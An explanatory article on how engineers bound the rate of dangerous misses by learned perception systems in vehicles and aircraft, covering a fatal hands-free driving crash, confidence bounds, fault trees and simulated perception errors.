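# Bounding Rare Perception Failures by Simulation Before Deployment

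## What must be bounded, and why is field testing not enough?

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that turns raw signals, such as camera images and radar echoes, into a description of a vehicle's surroundings. Cars, trains and aircraft increasingly use learned perception systems, in which a trained model does part of this work, to find obstacles and read signs. Every such system sometimes misses something. Before a vehicle enters public service, its makers and regulators want to know that dangerous misses will stay below a safety objective, which is the highest probability or rate of a dangerous event that the safety assessment allows. Dangerous misses within this limit are so rare, however, that a field test of practical length will probably contain none. Engineers therefore measure how the perception system errs, reproduce those errors in simulation, and calculate how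 often the whole vehicle will fail.

### From a missed vehicle to a collision

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a Hyundai Elantra that was stationary in the left lane behind a stopped Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, using a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the system's data for the last two seconds and published them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

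Two seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, probably a car that had just swerved around the obstruction. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, six consecutive entries showed no vehicle. A stationary vehicle appeared at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5, and the car never braked.

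A detector that misses a car in one camera image, or frame, will often find it in the next. Tracking software links these detections into a track, which represents one object with a position and a speed. It can usually maintain the track through one or two missed frames, but not through a long run of them. In Philadelphia, the system lost the swerving car as its lead vehicle and did not identify the Elantra as the new lead vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact. Hard braking at that point, at 8 metres per second squared, would have slowed the car by only about 7 mph. The same braking two seconds before impact would have stopped the car in about 63 metres, when the Elantra was about 64 metres away.

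The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. She was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, and a system of this kind leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. In a driverless car, nobody is watching the road to catch what the system misses. Designers can't simply make the system more sensitive, because fewer misses generally mean more false alarms. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can be mistaken for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind.

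### Which errors count

Most perception errors do no harm. A detector may miss a parked car across the street or a truck pulling away without changing how the vehicle drives. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF means mean time between failures), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's safety decision, so that the vehicle brakes hard without cause or fails to brake hard when it must. They call it severe if the resulting collision could seriously injure or kill someone.

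For one car following another they give an exact test. Write d_real for the true gap, d_per for the gap that the perception system reports, and d_safe for the smallest gap that the planner's driving rules permit. A dangerous miss is a case where

d_per > d_safe > d_real,

so that the gap looks sufficient and is not. A vehicle that the detector overlooks altogether counts as infinitely far away.

Even then, the error can hurt somebody only in certain situations. Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of severe errors by the share of driving time that a car spends in such situations. They estimate that share at about 20% from 150 hours of drone recordings of German highways, so about four out of five severe errors would have no consequence. The share is 31% at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h.

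The multiplication is valid only if errors and dangerous situations are independent, and the Philadelphia crash gives some reason to doubt that they are. Night, high speed, a stopped car and another vehicle swerving nearby made the situation dangerous. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that these same circumstances keep current radar and camera systems from reaching the confidence needed to brake.

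### Frames, encounters, hours and miles

A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as one approach to a stopped vehicle in the lane. The failure probability is the chance of failure per demand, and the hazard rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use the failure probability for systems that act only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, and a rate for systems in continuous control. For flight controls, they suggest counting failures per flight, since the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

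A detector with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same input, but its failures can still be described by a probability because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument for software in general. A program does not wear out, and its faults are present from the first day, but it fails at random times because the inputs that trigger those faults arrive unpredictably.

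The choice of unit can make the same result several times larger or smaller. Oboril and colleagues ran PointPillars, a detector that uses laser distance measurements, on 25,200 frames (1.4 hours) of recorded driving. They found three severe misses, which together lasted 17 frames. The table converts this result into different units, using their 20% share of dangerous situations, an average speed of 62 mph and, for the last row, an assumed 300 encounters in the recording.

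| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per frame | 17 / 25,200 | 0.07% |
| Missed frames per hour | 17 / 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Separate misses per hour | 3 / 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Collisions per hour | 2.1 × 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Collisions per mile | 0.43 / 62 | 0.007 |
| Misses per encounter | 3 / 300 | 1% |

Oboril and colleagues treated every frame as a new situation, so they started from 12.1 errors per hour (misprinted in the paper as errors per second) and calculated one collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead of 17 frames from the same recording gives one collision about every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge the problem and leave the duration of errors to later work. They used an academic detector that finds around 90% of objects, so neither figure describes a car on the road.

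If every frame failed independently with the same probability p, then at K frames per hour the chance of at least one failure in t hours would be 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or roughly Kpt when Kpt is small. Butler and Finelli used this formula to convert a failure limit of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, at ten inputs per second, into 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. But successive images of one dark car on one dark road are not independent trials. For perception, it is safer to treat each encounter as one demand on the system. The hazard rate is then the number of demands per hour times the probability of a dangerous failure per demand. If a car meets two demands an hour and is allowed one dangerous failure in ten million hours, its limit is one dangerous failure in 20 million demands.

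The number and kind of demands depend on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and allowed to operate. Ford allowed hands-free driving on selected mapped highways at up to 80 mph, and a work zone alone did not switch the system off. The Philadelphia crash therefore happened where the system was allowed to run, in circumstances that the NTSB thought the car's collision avoidance probably could not handle.

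### An estimate is not a bound

If a test produces x failures in n demands, the point estimate of the failure probability is x/n. For the three misses in 1.4 hours, the corresponding estimate is 2.1 per hour, but another 1.4 hours might easily have contained one miss, or six. A safety assessment needs an upper confidence bound, a value that the true failure probability exceeds only with a stated small chance under the method's assumptions. If misses arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound here is 5.5 per hour, more than twice the estimate.

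The difference matters most when a test contains no failures. The point estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe. The bound follows from a short calculation. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which a clean test would be just a 5% stroke of luck:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

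For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.003. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6.

"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were higher than the bound, a test this long would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). Readers often misread it as a 95% probability that the true value lies below the bound.

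The rule also applies to hours of operation. After T failure-free hours, the bound on the hourly failure rate is 3/T. Oboril and colleagues take one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the human rate and suggest that automated vehicles should be 10 to 100 times better. The stricter target is one in ten million per hour, which would take 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, failure-free hours to demonstrate. One car driving day and night would need about 3,400 years, and a thousand cars would need 3.4 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

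All of this assumes a constant failure rate and independent trials. Zhao and colleagues point out that a major software update or a move to another country can change the rate, so hours driven before the change are evidence about a somewhat different system. The test distribution (how often each condition occurs in the test) must also resemble the deployment distribution (how often it occurs in service). Thirty million hours on empty daytime highways would bound the failure rate only for those conditions.

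### The arguments of 1993 and 2016

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known version of this calculation, which estimates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 mph.

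That was their most favourable case. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to bound their rate. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

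A larger fleet finishes testing in fewer years but must still drive the same total number of miles, and a fleet large enough to finish quickly already exposes the public to the risk being tested. Prior evidence can raise or lower the required mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) changes the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million or 476 million, depending on how strongly the assessor already believed the car was safe.

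Software engineers had met the same problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. They also examined extrapolating from repairs, where testers fix each bug as it appears and project the falling failure rate forward. For one program in their data, the projection reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

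Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Anyone who makes the same claim after less testing had most of that confidence before the test began, and must justify it some other way.

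Later authors have often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, typically one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had not meant to set a specific number. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that someone can practically collect.

### Calculating the whole from its parts

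Butler and Finelli's formulas imply that some systems could be tested in a practical amount of time. The expected testing time before a failure is proportional to the number of inputs the system handles per hour and to the time each test takes. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second and cannot slow down.

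A simulation needs less computing if it counts encounters instead of frames. At two encounters an hour, 30 million hours contain 60 million encounters. One processor would finish in about 70 days if each encounter took a tenth of a second to compute, or in 19 years if each took ten seconds. A few hundred processors could share the longer job.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the more important question had become how trustworthy the test equipment and the method for judging each outcome were. This problem is more serious for perception because a simulated encounter is informative only if the simulated detector errs in the same way as the real one.

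The proposal is therefore to test the parts, which fail often enough for their failures to be counted. Engineers measure how often and in what circumstances the detector misses things, feed simulated errors of the same kind to the planning and braking software, and combine the results into a failure rate for the whole vehicle. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. A fault tree multiplies the probabilities of independent failures, so two parts that each fail once in 5,000 demands would fail together once in 25 million, and 15,000 demands without a failure are enough to bound either part's rate at one in 5,000.

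Littlewood and Strigini considered this approach in 1993, under the name structural reliability modelling. They granted that it had worked well for mechanical and electronic systems, but doubted that it would extend to design faults. Applying it to perception requires three assumptions. The list of hazards must be complete, because a failure missing from the model adds nothing to the calculated rate. The model must correctly represent the dependence between errors, because one patch of fog can blind two sensors that the calculation treats as independent. Finally, the test must represent real use, both in the mix of conditions and in the errors the detector makes under each condition.

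## Can a fault tree give a learned detector a failure probability?

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a dangerous outcome (the top event) into the combinations of smaller failures (basic events) that cause it. Bell Laboratories introduced the method in the early 1960s, and Boeing developed it into a tool for calculation, as *JFTA-Bench* (2026) recounts. The calculation assumes that the probability of every basic event is known precisely, as *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) points out. Engineers can usually get this probability from failure records for a valve or a relay, but for a learned detector they first have to decide what the probability would mean.

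### Gates and their formulas

Gates connect the events in the tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, this becomes P(A) × P(B). The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input occurs:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

For independent events, this equals 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)). The output of a k-out-of-n gate occurs if at least k of its n inputs occur. If each input occurs independently with the same probability p,

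P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, analyzes an industrial shutdown system that fails if both of its detection paths fail or both of its valves fail. Each valve is out of action 0.66% of the time. Multiplying the two valves' probabilities gives a 0.0043% chance that both are out of action at once, which is about 95% of the whole system's failure probability. This calculation is correct only if the valves fail independently. If they always failed together, the system would be unavailable almost 150 times as often.

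When nobody knows how the failures are related, adding the input probabilities of an OR gate can only overstate the risk, because it counts any overlap twice. Multiplying the input probabilities of an AND gate can understate the risk badly, so the only safe figure is the probability of the least likely input.

Jahanian warns about fault trees in which one failure makes the outcome less likely. In a gas leak example, a formula that normally gives an upper bound returned 0.002494, slightly below the exact answer of 0.0025. A perception failure can likewise make a collision less likely, as when a car brakes for an imaginary obstacle and so avoids a real one that it missed.

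### Why software usually has no number

Aviation authorities limit how often dangerous events may happen, and engineers divide those limits among the parts of the aircraft, but only for hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Software instead receives a development assurance level, which requires a more rigorous process for finding and correcting errors when the consequences of a failure are worse.

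There is no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors, according to Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools. Engineers can measure how often valves of the same type fail and reuse that rate. But a software fault is a mistake that testers remove when they find it, so the recorded failures come from a program that no longer exists.

Other industries have been more willing to estimate how often software fails. A subcommittee at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard two proposals for doing so. One used expert judgement to convert a program's fault density into a failure rate, and the subcommittee was sceptical of it. The other ran the software on accident scenarios from a risk assessment to estimate its probability of failure per demand, using a control system at an Idaho test reactor as the example. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, by Chu,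 Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, collected real incidents from nuclear plants and elsewhere to learn how risk models could include them. Even in aerospace, the FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) contains a fault tree for software and computing errors.

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues for an exception for learned components. A trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic, but some images reach it more often than others. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong:

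P(failure) = Σ P(x) × w(x), summed over all inputs x,

where w(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Suppose a camera could see only 1,000 different images, all equally likely, and the network got 20 of them wrong. Its failure probability would be 2%. If those 20 images became twice as common, it would be 4%, although nothing in the network had changed. The number belongs to the network and its surroundings together.

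Butler and Finelli used nearly the same reasoning for all software in 1993, so it can't by itself justify treating learned detectors differently. The better justification is that a trained detector may still miss one image in ten, and its developers can count those misses but can't repair them one by one. Pai acknowledges that a basic event for insufficient performance departs from the recommended practice for aircraft fault trees, but expects future rules to require a link between safety objectives and the performance of learned components.

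### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai's example is a camera system that watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they approach one. The pilots are still the main safeguard, so a failure of the warning counts as minor and is allowed to happen once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment set missed signs' share of that limit at 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

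At 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must recognise signs from 85 metres away, so it has about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to do it. It uses 12 images and confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, in any order. A failure therefore requires at least 7 misses, which makes it the output of a 7-out-of-12 gate. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the formula gives:

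| Misses in 12 images | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 or more | remaining terms | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A system whose detector misses one image in ten thus misses one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the objective's limit of 2 in 10,000. The detector could reach a miss rate of 0.124 before the system hit that limit, but Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Requiring 7 detections would lower the permitted miss rate to about 0.08, while requiring only 5 would raise it to about 0.17 but make false alarms more likely. The calculation leaves out false alarms because Pai considers only scenes that contain a sign, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

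The result also assumes that misses on different images are independent. Consecutive images of one sign resemble each other, and if their misses cluster, the failure probability can be far higher than 5 in 100,000.

How many test images would show that the miss rate is low enough? Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to stray from the true one. For n independent samples,

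P(the two rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small allowed chance δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and makes ε half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1, which is 0.012. Then

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288,

or 26,393 images after rounding up. If the detector misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, with 99.9% confidence. At that rate and under independence, the system would miss about one sign in 10,000, half the limit. Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of the fact that the miss rate is near 0.1, and so it asks for more data than necessary. A normal approximation to the binomial would need about 6,800 images.

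These images must be independent, and the safest way to ensure that is to take one from each of 26,393 approaches to a sign. About 34,500 approaches with no missed signs would support the limit directly at the same confidence, without any assumption about how the misses within one approach are related. But this direct test is harder to pass. A system that truly missed 5 signs in 100,000 would have less than a one in five chance of passing. For an objective this mild, the calculation therefore saves some testing, but not much. The saving grows as the objective becomes stricter, because the number of approaches needed for direct testing grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, while the required miss rate per image changes much more slowly.

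### A budget is not evidence

Pai's tree divides a limit among the parts to set a requirement for each, but it does not show that any part meets its requirement. Pai says this explicitly and uses the distinction to defend the assumption that images are independent. The assumption helps to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated image sequences. They must check the limit of 2 in 10,000 as well as the miss rate, because a detector could meet the required miss rate and still exceed the limit.

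In some published fault trees, the failure rates are all allocated from a target rather than measured. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) presents a tree for collisions of automated cars, with 29 basic events. It allows the whole car 100 FIT ("failures in time", or failures per billion hours), which is one collision in ten million hours. This target comes from an automotive standard that applies it to random hardware failures. The paper assigns failure rates to the basic events at random, keeping the total within 100 FIT. At 100 FIT, the probability of a collision over 10,000 hours of operation is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.001.

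They conclude that perception contributes most to the risk, with 46 FIT. This follows almost entirely from the shape of the tree. A single failure is enough to cause a collision in 18 places, 8 of them in perception. Dividing 100 FIT equally among the 18 would have given perception 44. "Failure to detect existing objects" receives 6.46 FIT, or one failure in about 155 million hours. Oboril and colleagues calculated a collision every 0.4 hours for the academic detector they tested. The tree doesn't show how to close that gap, but it may still be useful to designers as a list of targets.

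Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) proposes giving each basic event in the tree a histogram of measurements from simulated and real driving, such as the times between violations of a safety limit. The company considers a single failure probability adequate for hardware but not for software or learned components. A computer draws a value from each histogram, calculates the top event, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results.

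This uses evidence where Dai and Kantarci use random numbers. It also lets engineers compare the simulated histograms with the real ones and look for the cause where they disagree most. The company admits, however, that it has no clear way to decide how much disagreement is safe. Under the proposal, acceptability depends on the expected value at the top of the tree, which is an estimate, not an upper confidence bound. The AND gates also still multiply their inputs, so using histograms does not account for dependence between them.

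### Multiplying errors by dangerous situations

The simplest fault tree from a detector to a crash has a single AND gate, which joins the severe errors and dangerous situations that Oboril and colleagues multiply. The errors enter as a rate and the situations as a probability, which matters because two rates can't simply be multiplied. In Jahanian's example, two independent failures that each occur 0.01 times a year and last five hours coincide about once in nine million years. Multiplying their rates would give once in 10,000 years.

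The full model adds up the results for misses and false alarms, for each speed range and each type of road. On highways, Oboril and colleagues drop the false alarms. At 130 km/h, a false alarm would have to make the car brake hard for a full second, with another car less than 20 metres behind, to cause a severe collision. What remains is

crash rate = Σ (share of time at speed i) × (miss rate at speed i) × (chance of a dangerous situation at speed i).

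If the miss rate is the same at every speed, it can be taken outside the sum, and the rest is a single factor. For German highways it is

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199.

Because dangerous situations make up 20% of driving time, a target of one severe crash in ten million hours allows one severe miss in about two million hours. Harmless traffic therefore relaxes the requirement only fivefold, which helps little when the target is so far from being met.

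Besides the assumption that errors and situations are independent, the factor of 0.199 has two weaknesses, which Oboril and colleagues point out. The distribution of speeds kept changing as they added recordings, so 150 hours were not enough to represent German highways. The recordings also show human drivers, and an automated car that keeps a different distance from the car in front would get into dangerous situations at a different rate.

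### Errors of degree, and errors in time

A basic event in a fault tree either happens or does not, but a distance estimate can be wrong by one metre or by fifty. The usual remedy is a threshold, such as Oboril and colleagues' test of whether the reported gap looks safe when the real one is not. If the safe gap is 60 metres and the system places a car at 61 metres when it is really at 58, the error counts as a miss, just as if the system had overlooked the car. An error of 30 metres at long range may not count at all. A threshold is reasonable if the only question is whether the vehicle brakes, but it works less well for errors that add up. For example, a small distance error and a small speed error can each be harmless alone but together delay braking.

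A Bayesian network is a more flexible option. It is a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes that these networks generalise fault trees, and Dai and Kantarci show how to convert a fault tree into a network by making each event a variable with two values and each gate a table of zeros and ones. An engineer can then replace the zeros and ones with probabilities in between, divide distance errors into small, medium and large, or let fog influence two sensors at once. BMW's risk calculation for a released car uses a Bayesian network.

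A Bayesian network needs more data than a fault tree. A variable with five influences of three values each needs a table with 243 rows, all of which have to be filled in. Converting a tree to a network adds no information on its own, so Dai and Kantarci's network returned the same collision probability as their tree, 0.001.

Ordinary gates also ignore the order and duration of failures, although a detector that misses every second frame is much less dangerous than one that misses the same number in a row. *JFTA-Bench* notes that dynamic fault trees address this with additional gates and time dependencies. Another approach is to work out how many misses it takes to cause a crash and count every sequence that contains that many.

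In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The detector, again PointPillars, processes ten frames a second. The tracking software loses a vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, then leads to a crash, for a total of 14 misses. Salay and colleagues treat any approach with at least 14 misses in 55 frames as a crash, even if the misses are not consecutive. Some of those sequences are harmless, so this overstates the danger, which is acceptable in an upper bound.

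| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Largest share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the columns gives a bound of about 1 crash in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The cause is the small sample. With three misses in 67 frames, the true rate could be much higher than 4.5%, and requiring 14 misses magnifies the difference.

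Salay and colleagues report a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which looks small because a frame is so short. They assume a stopped car at every intersection and intersections 500 metres apart, so a car at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour. At that rate, the bound is one crash in about 126 hours.

Even this bound is too low, because they use a normal approximation for the confidence limits, which is unreliable with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation raises the upper limit for crowded scenes from 11.0% to 15.4%, and the bound to one crash in about eight hours. They also assume that misses are independent, but accept that this fails for an unusual-looking car: if the detector misses it once, it will probably miss it every time.

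### A bound that needs no independence

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid the assumption altogether. They imagine a car on a straight, single-lane road that brakes as soon as one frame places an obstacle within a set distance. It hits the obstacle only if every frame fails. However closely the frames are related, the chance that all of them fail cannot exceed the chance that any particular one does:

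P(all frames fail) ≤ the smallest P(frame j fails).

Multiplying the upper limits on its two inputs gives a safe figure for an AND gate. If a car meets fewer than 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and the chosen frame fails with a probability below 0.001, there will be fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. Each limit comes from its own data and has a small probability of being wrong. The combined bound's probability of being wrong is at most the sum of those two, so two limits at 95% confidence support a result at 90%.

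Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that 15,922 perception samples and a survey of about 26,500 kilometres of road would be enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a car meets a target of one collision in a million kilometres. The calculation assumes that the true values are half of their limits, and allows each part of the test an 80% chance of success. Showing that the car meets the target by driving would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision, at the same confidence.

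In return, the detector has to be far better. A miss rate of 0.1 per image met Pai's requirement but would be a hundred times too high here. The analysis also assumes that the car drives at a constant speed towards stationary objects and that false alarms do no harm. Under those assumptions, the result is a true upper bound, which none of the calculations that multiply miss rates frame by frame can provide.

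### Branches nobody thought of

All these bounds cover only the failures that somebody put into the model. For example, the earlier assessment of Pai's aircraft, by Dmitriev and colleagues, treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if equipment had broken down. But an alert can also be missing while all the equipment is working, because the network did not recognise the sign. The assessment had misclassified the failure most typical of a learned detector, and Pai had to redraw the tree.

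Salay and colleagues' reply is to give the unknown a place in the sum:

crash probability ≤ residual + Σ (bound for each listed hazard).

The residual accounts for all crashes that perception errors cause in situations missing from the list. In their example they leave it blank, so the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unknown amount. A US government catalogue of pre-crash situations covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and they suggest that the other 0.6% could serve as a basis for the residual.

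That figure describes crashes by human drivers, and a car with a learned detector may crash in situations that people handle easily, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge by listing it as an assumption. The figure is also only a share of crashes. Turning it into a crash probability requires multiplying it by the automated car's total crash rate, which is what the calculation is supposed to find.

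Edge Case Research likewise lists unknown triggering conditions among the open problems of its method, and plans to keep checking the tree against fleet data after release. Vaicenavicius and colleagues think engineers may be able to list enough of the dangerous conditions when they understand how a system works. They write that for a black box, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a "perfect storm" of unfortunate conditions.

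## Where do simulated perception errors come from?

A fault tree needs only one miss rate for each basic event, but a driving simulator needs more because the planning software receives a new list of surrounding objects several times a second and reacts to it. To put realistic errors into that list, engineers can render artificial camera images and laser scans and run the real detector on them. Or they can replace the sensors and detector with a perception error model, a statistical model that takes the true scene and returns what the detector would report, including its errors.

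### Rendering images for the real detector

Rendering produces artificial images and runs the real detector on them, so nobody has to list the detector's errors in advance. If the detector mistakes a bollard for a pedestrian or misses a whole row of parked cars, it can do so in the simulator too. However, it may respond differently to an artificial image than to a real one.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) describes the trade-offs of two established simulation methods, game engines and diffusion models. Game engines run fast and let vehicles react to each other, but someone has to build every object, and simplified materials and physics make rendered scenes differ from recorded ones. Diffusion models, which generate images from learned patterns, produce more realistic pictures, but they are slow and have no underlying three-dimensional scene, so successive frames may be inconsistent. This inconsistency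 is a serious defect in tests that measure for how many frames in a row a detector misses a car.

Newer systems rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from other positions. Neural radiance fields use a network that gives the colour and density of every point, while Gaussian splatting uses many soft coloured blobs. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiance fields typically render one or two images a second and need hours to rebuild a ten-second clip. The paper's own system, from the self-driving company Waabi, stores the scene in small cubes, renders 54 camera images a second on one graphics card, and rebuilds a scene in about 19 minutes.

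Chen and colleagues also ran the same detector on 187 highway recordings and on rendered copies of them. They treated the detections on the real recordings as correct and scored the detections on the copies by average precision, which equals 1 for a perfect match and falls when the detector misses objects or reports extra ones. Average precision was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for an earlier simulator.

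Rendered images seem to degrade driving decisions less than detections. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a planner trained only on real data on neural renderings. The planner's map of its surroundings got worse, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. In one urban scenario, *Cam2Sim* (2026) found that images from Gaussian splatting brought a car's behaviour closer to real runs than standard simulator images did. But both results describe ordinary driving, and neither would change noticeably if rendering removed a miss that occurs once in a million encounters.

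*SimFusion* (2026) gives a reason to distrust this kind of agreement. It compares a simple simulator with a detailed one and finds that they gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3% for another. In most of these scenarios, nothing went wrong in either simulator, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. When the results differed, the simple simulator had usually missed a failure.

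Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that a detector did worse on simulated data than on real data, mainly because the sensor data differed. It adds that detectors often also do worse when moved between two real cars with different sensors.

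### Replacing the detector with a model

Rendering and detection also take computing time. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) measured 1.64 seconds per frame on a laptop processor with rendered laser scans and the real detector, and 0.087 seconds with an error model. A graphics card would narrow the gap by speeding up the detector. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues estimate that a simulator that models only motion and passes the objects straight to the planner could run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

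Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define the model by a short formula:

perceived world = true world + error.

A simulator already contains the true state of the world, so only the perception error needs modelling. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same formula and concentrates on random jumps, measurement noise, and bias within a fixed limit.

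| | Rendering | Perception error model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | The real detector, run on artificial data | Statistics of the detector's recorded errors |
| What it preserves | Every kind of error the detector makes, if the images are good enough | Error rates measured on real roads, if the data come from there |
| What it loses | Effects that the renderer gets wrong, such as glare | Kinds of error and conditions that the modellers left out |
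| Time per frame (Sadeghi and colleagues) | 1.64 seconds | 0.087 seconds |
| After a detector update | Run the new version | Measure and fit again |

### Building an error model step by step

The 2023 study by Piazzoni and colleagues used a public dataset and open-source software, so its construction is easy to follow.

Piazzoni and colleagues replayed the recordings in nuScenes, a labelled driving dataset, through the perception software of the open-source driving system Apollo and saved the lists of objects it detected. The dataset contains 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Labels give the true position of every object twice a second, which makes about 40,000 labelled moments in 5.6 hours of driving.

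Measuring perception errors requires a rule for matching reported objects to real ones. Piazzoni and colleagues allowed a match only within 10 metres, so a car reported 9 metres from its true position counts as detected with a large position error, while one reported 11 metres away counts as missed. A different limit would turn some misses into position errors, or the reverse, even if the detector stayed the same.

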